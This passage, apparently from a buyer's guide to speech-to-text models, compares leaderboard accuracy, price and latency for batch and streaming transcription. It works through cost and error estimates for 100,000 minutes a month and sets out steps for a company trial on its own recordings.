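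Speed and price also change faster than accuracy. According to Artificial Analysis, the speed on the leaderboard is a median over the last seven days and includes network delay. MAI-Transcribe-1.5's speed factor fell from about 276 in June to 80 in November. For MAI-Transcribe-2, eWeek reported 411 at launch, while the leaderboard showed 304 in October and 342 in November.

Some providers charge by the length of the audio, and others by processing time or by tokens, the small pieces of text and sound that a language model handles. For the last two, Artificial Analysis processes a sample and converts the bill into a price per 1,000 minutes of audio. Other recordings may therefore cost more or less than the price in the table.

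Between late October and late November, the listed price of Gemini 3 Flash fell from $13.70 to $4.17, and Resonant-1's rose from $3.60 to $22.33. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the providers changed their prices or Artificial Analysis revised its estimates. A price of zero may not last either. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Flash was listed at zero in October and at $1.51 a month later.

Microsoft describes the price of MAI-Transcribe-2, $0.10 an hour, as an offer until the end of 2026. Its two previous transcription models cost $6 per 1,000 minutes, or $0.36 an hour. At that price, MAI-Transcribe-2 would no longer eliminate Scribe v2, and neither would any other model in the November table.

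### An example with 100,000 minutes a month

Suppose that a company transcribes 100,000 minutes of recordings a month and that people speak at 150 words a minute. That makes 15 million words. Multiplying them by the error rate gives the expected number of errors:

| Model | Monthly cost | Word errors | Processing time, one file at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | $282 | 255,000 | 83 hours |
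| Scribe v3 | $333 | 285,000 | 30 hours |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | $167 | 300,000 | 5 hours |
| Xing-Audio4.0-ASR-Preview | $151 | 300,000 | 104 hours |
| Scribe v2 | $367 | 330,000 | 19 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (High) | $1,815 | 420,000 | 183 hours |

Gemini 3.1 Pro costs almost five times as much as Scribe v2 and makes 90,000 more errors. It might still be worth the money if the company also wanted summaries of the recordings or answers to questions about them, but it is a bad choice for transcription alone.

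All six models could finish the month's work in time, even processing one file at a time. Speed hardly matters for an archive processed overnight, but it does when someone is waiting for the transcript, such as a journalist who has just finished an interview. For an hour of audio, the journalist would wait about 11 seconds with MAI-Transcribe-2 and nearly four minutes with Xing-Audio4.0.

The choice between accuracy and price depends on whether someone will correct the errors. Alibaba's model costs $115 a month more than MAI-Transcribe-2 and makes 45,000 fewer errors. If an editor corrects every error and needs five seconds for each, Alibaba's model saves more than 62 hours of work, which is easily worth the extra $115. If the company only wants to search the transcripts and nobody reads most of them, Whisper Large v3 Turbo on Groq would be adequate, at $67 and with about 690,000 errors.

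A company that already uses Scribe v2 would save $200 a month by moving to MAI-Transcribe-2, but a few hours of a programmer's time could cost as much, and the saving might end when Microsoft's offer expires.

The error counts are only rough estimates for other audio. On VoiceCodeBench's workplace recordings, Scribe v2 had a word error rate of 6.9%, which would mean more than a million errors a month, about three times the number in the table. The ranking can also change. AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro is behind Scribe v2 on AA-WER but had a lower word error rate on those recordings.

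The other assumptions are also uncertain. Many providers charge for the silence and hold music in phone calls, which contain no words to transcribe. Rounding alone could change each count by 7,500. The counts also leave out errors in capitalization and punctuation, which an editor may have to correct.

### Live transcription

A streaming model produces partial transcripts, which it may still change as it receives more audio, and final transcripts, which no longer change. For example, a partial transcript might first read "I want to move my point" before the model corrects the last word to "appointment".

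Artificial Analysis introduced its test of streaming speech-to-text models around the end of May 2026. The aggregator Backlist (2026) lists the company's X post under 28 May, and the full article, *Announcing AA-WER Streaming, our new benchmark measuring streaming Speech to Text models* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), followed on 2 June.

The test plays each recording to the model at the speed of speech, while Silero, a voice activity detector, detects when the speech ends. The test then signals the model to produce its final transcript. Timing starts once the test has sent both the last of the speech and the signal, and stops when the next final transcript arrives. The measured time includes network delay.

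For models that don't accept such a signal, the test uses the first final transcript that arrives within two seconds of the end of speech. If none arrives in that time, it uses a partial transcript.

The test also records the first text that arrives after the end of speech, with its own delay and error rate. An early partial is useful when the caller only has to answer yes or no. A voice agent can also start preparing its reply from the partial text and discard the reply if the final text turns out to be different. How risky this is depends on the model, as some of the first results show:

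| Model | Error rate of first partial | Error rate of final transcript |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.65% | 3.64% |
| Cartesia Ink-2, external endpoints | 4.33% | 3.66% |
| OpenAI GPT Realtime Whisper | 7.5% | 5.1% |
| Mistral Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Deepgram Flux | 7.36% | 7.36% |

Cartesia's Ink-2 had the lowest final error rate, 3.59%, when it used "semantic" endpoints, which depend on what the speaker has said. With these, it took 0.21 seconds to return the final text, compared with 0.09 seconds with external endpoints, where a separate program signals that the speaker has finished. Scribe v2 Realtime took 0.14 seconds. Flux was the fastest at 0.02 seconds, but it made about twice as many errors as either of the other two models.

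A caller would probably not notice the difference between 0.09 and 0.14 seconds. The clock also starts too late to include the pause before an agent decides that the caller has finished. If that pause lasts half a second, shortening it may help more than changing the model, but too short a pause makes the agent interrupt people.

Streaming error rates are an imperfect measure of how much accuracy a model loses by transcribing live, because Artificial Analysis cuts the earnings calls into pieces of about 30 seconds for most streaming models but gives most batch models the whole call.

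The lead in this ranking also changed quickly. On 18 September, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) announced that the company's model was the most accurate of 32 streaming models on the leaderboard. Less than two weeks later, MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming took first place for both partial and final transcripts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot* (2026) reproduces the announcement by Artificial Analysis, which gives an error rate of 2.5% and a delay of 0.13 seconds.

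Microsoft's product page lists the same error rate, a delay of about 128 milliseconds and a temporary price of $0.54 an hour, or $9 per 1,000 minutes. The live model is now almost as accurate as Scribe v2 was on whole files in February. Google's live model had an error rate of 4.0% and a delay of 0.40 seconds in August, according to an Artificial Analysis post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced.

For 100,000 minutes a month, MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming would cost $900 and make about 375,000 errors. Scribe v2 Realtime, at its June price of $6.50 per 1,000 minutes, would cost $650 and make about 546,000 errors. Ink-2 with external endpoints would cost $400 and make about 549,000 errors, so it is better value than Scribe v2 Realtime unless the agent relies on partial transcripts.

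Microsoft charges more than five times as much for live transcription as for whole files. The live version also lacks speaker labels, word timestamps and keyword biasing, which lets customers supply names and technical terms that are likely to come up. A company that needs text during a call and an accurate record afterwards may do best to use the streaming model for the call and then run the recording through a batch model. At Microsoft's current prices, the second transcript would add about a fifth to the cost.

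### A trial on your own recordings

The leaderboard can reduce dozens of models to a few candidates. Only a trial shows how they perform on a company's own audio. Its steps are:

1. Make a shortlist. First remove the models that cannot do the job at all, because of the language, the maximum file size or the place where the provider processes the audio. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026), for example, sets a limit of 300 MB or two hours per file. An uncompressed stereo recording at CD quality reaches 300 MB after about 28 minutes. From the remaining models, pick three or four, including the one you already use.
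2. Decide what result would make you switch. A company might require a fifth fewer errors, or the same accuracy at half the price. If you set the rule after seeing the scores, it is easy to find a reason for the model you already liked.
3. Draw a sample of real recordings. Sixty extracts of five minutes, each with a different speaker, give 300 minutes and about 45,000 words. Have a person write or correct the reference transcripts.
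4. Transcribe the sample with every model on the same day. Choose comparable settings. MAI-Transcribe-2 has a "verbatim" style that keeps fillers and false starts and a "clean" style that removes them, so use the one that matches your references. If a model accepts a list of names, test it with and without the list, and don't build the list from the answers in the test. Save the unedited output.
5. Score all the transcripts with the same normaliser. For languages other than English, Mistral has published a normaliser that it uses to evaluate its models in more than 50 languages. Calculate the error rate for each speaker as well as the average. For a voice agent, also measure the delay from the end of speech, including your own network.
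6. Inspect the errors. Start with the recordings on which the models differ most, then check the names, numbers and other values that your work depends on, because word error rate can hide mistakes in them.
7. Repeat the trial when the endpoint changes. A new version number is the obvious signal, but a sudden change in speed, style or price is also a reason to check. Keep the sample and the references, so that a second round takes hours instead of weeks.

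At November prices, running 300 minutes of audio through the first four models on the leaderboard would cost less than $3 in total. Nearly all the expense is in the human work on the references, so leaving out a promising model would save little money.

A sample of this size can reveal only fairly large differences. If two models each get about 5% of the words wrong, the simple formula gives a margin of about 0.3 points on the difference. If errors cluster by speaker, the margin could be twice that. A 0.2-point gap like the one between Scribe v2 and MAI-Transcribe-2 would probably be too small to detect. In that case, the company can choose by price, speed or the kinds of error it found in step 6.

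It also helps to write the software so that switching models requires changing only a setting. Three models have led the batch ranking since February, and a company that rebuilt its system for each new leader would spend more on the changes than it gained from them.
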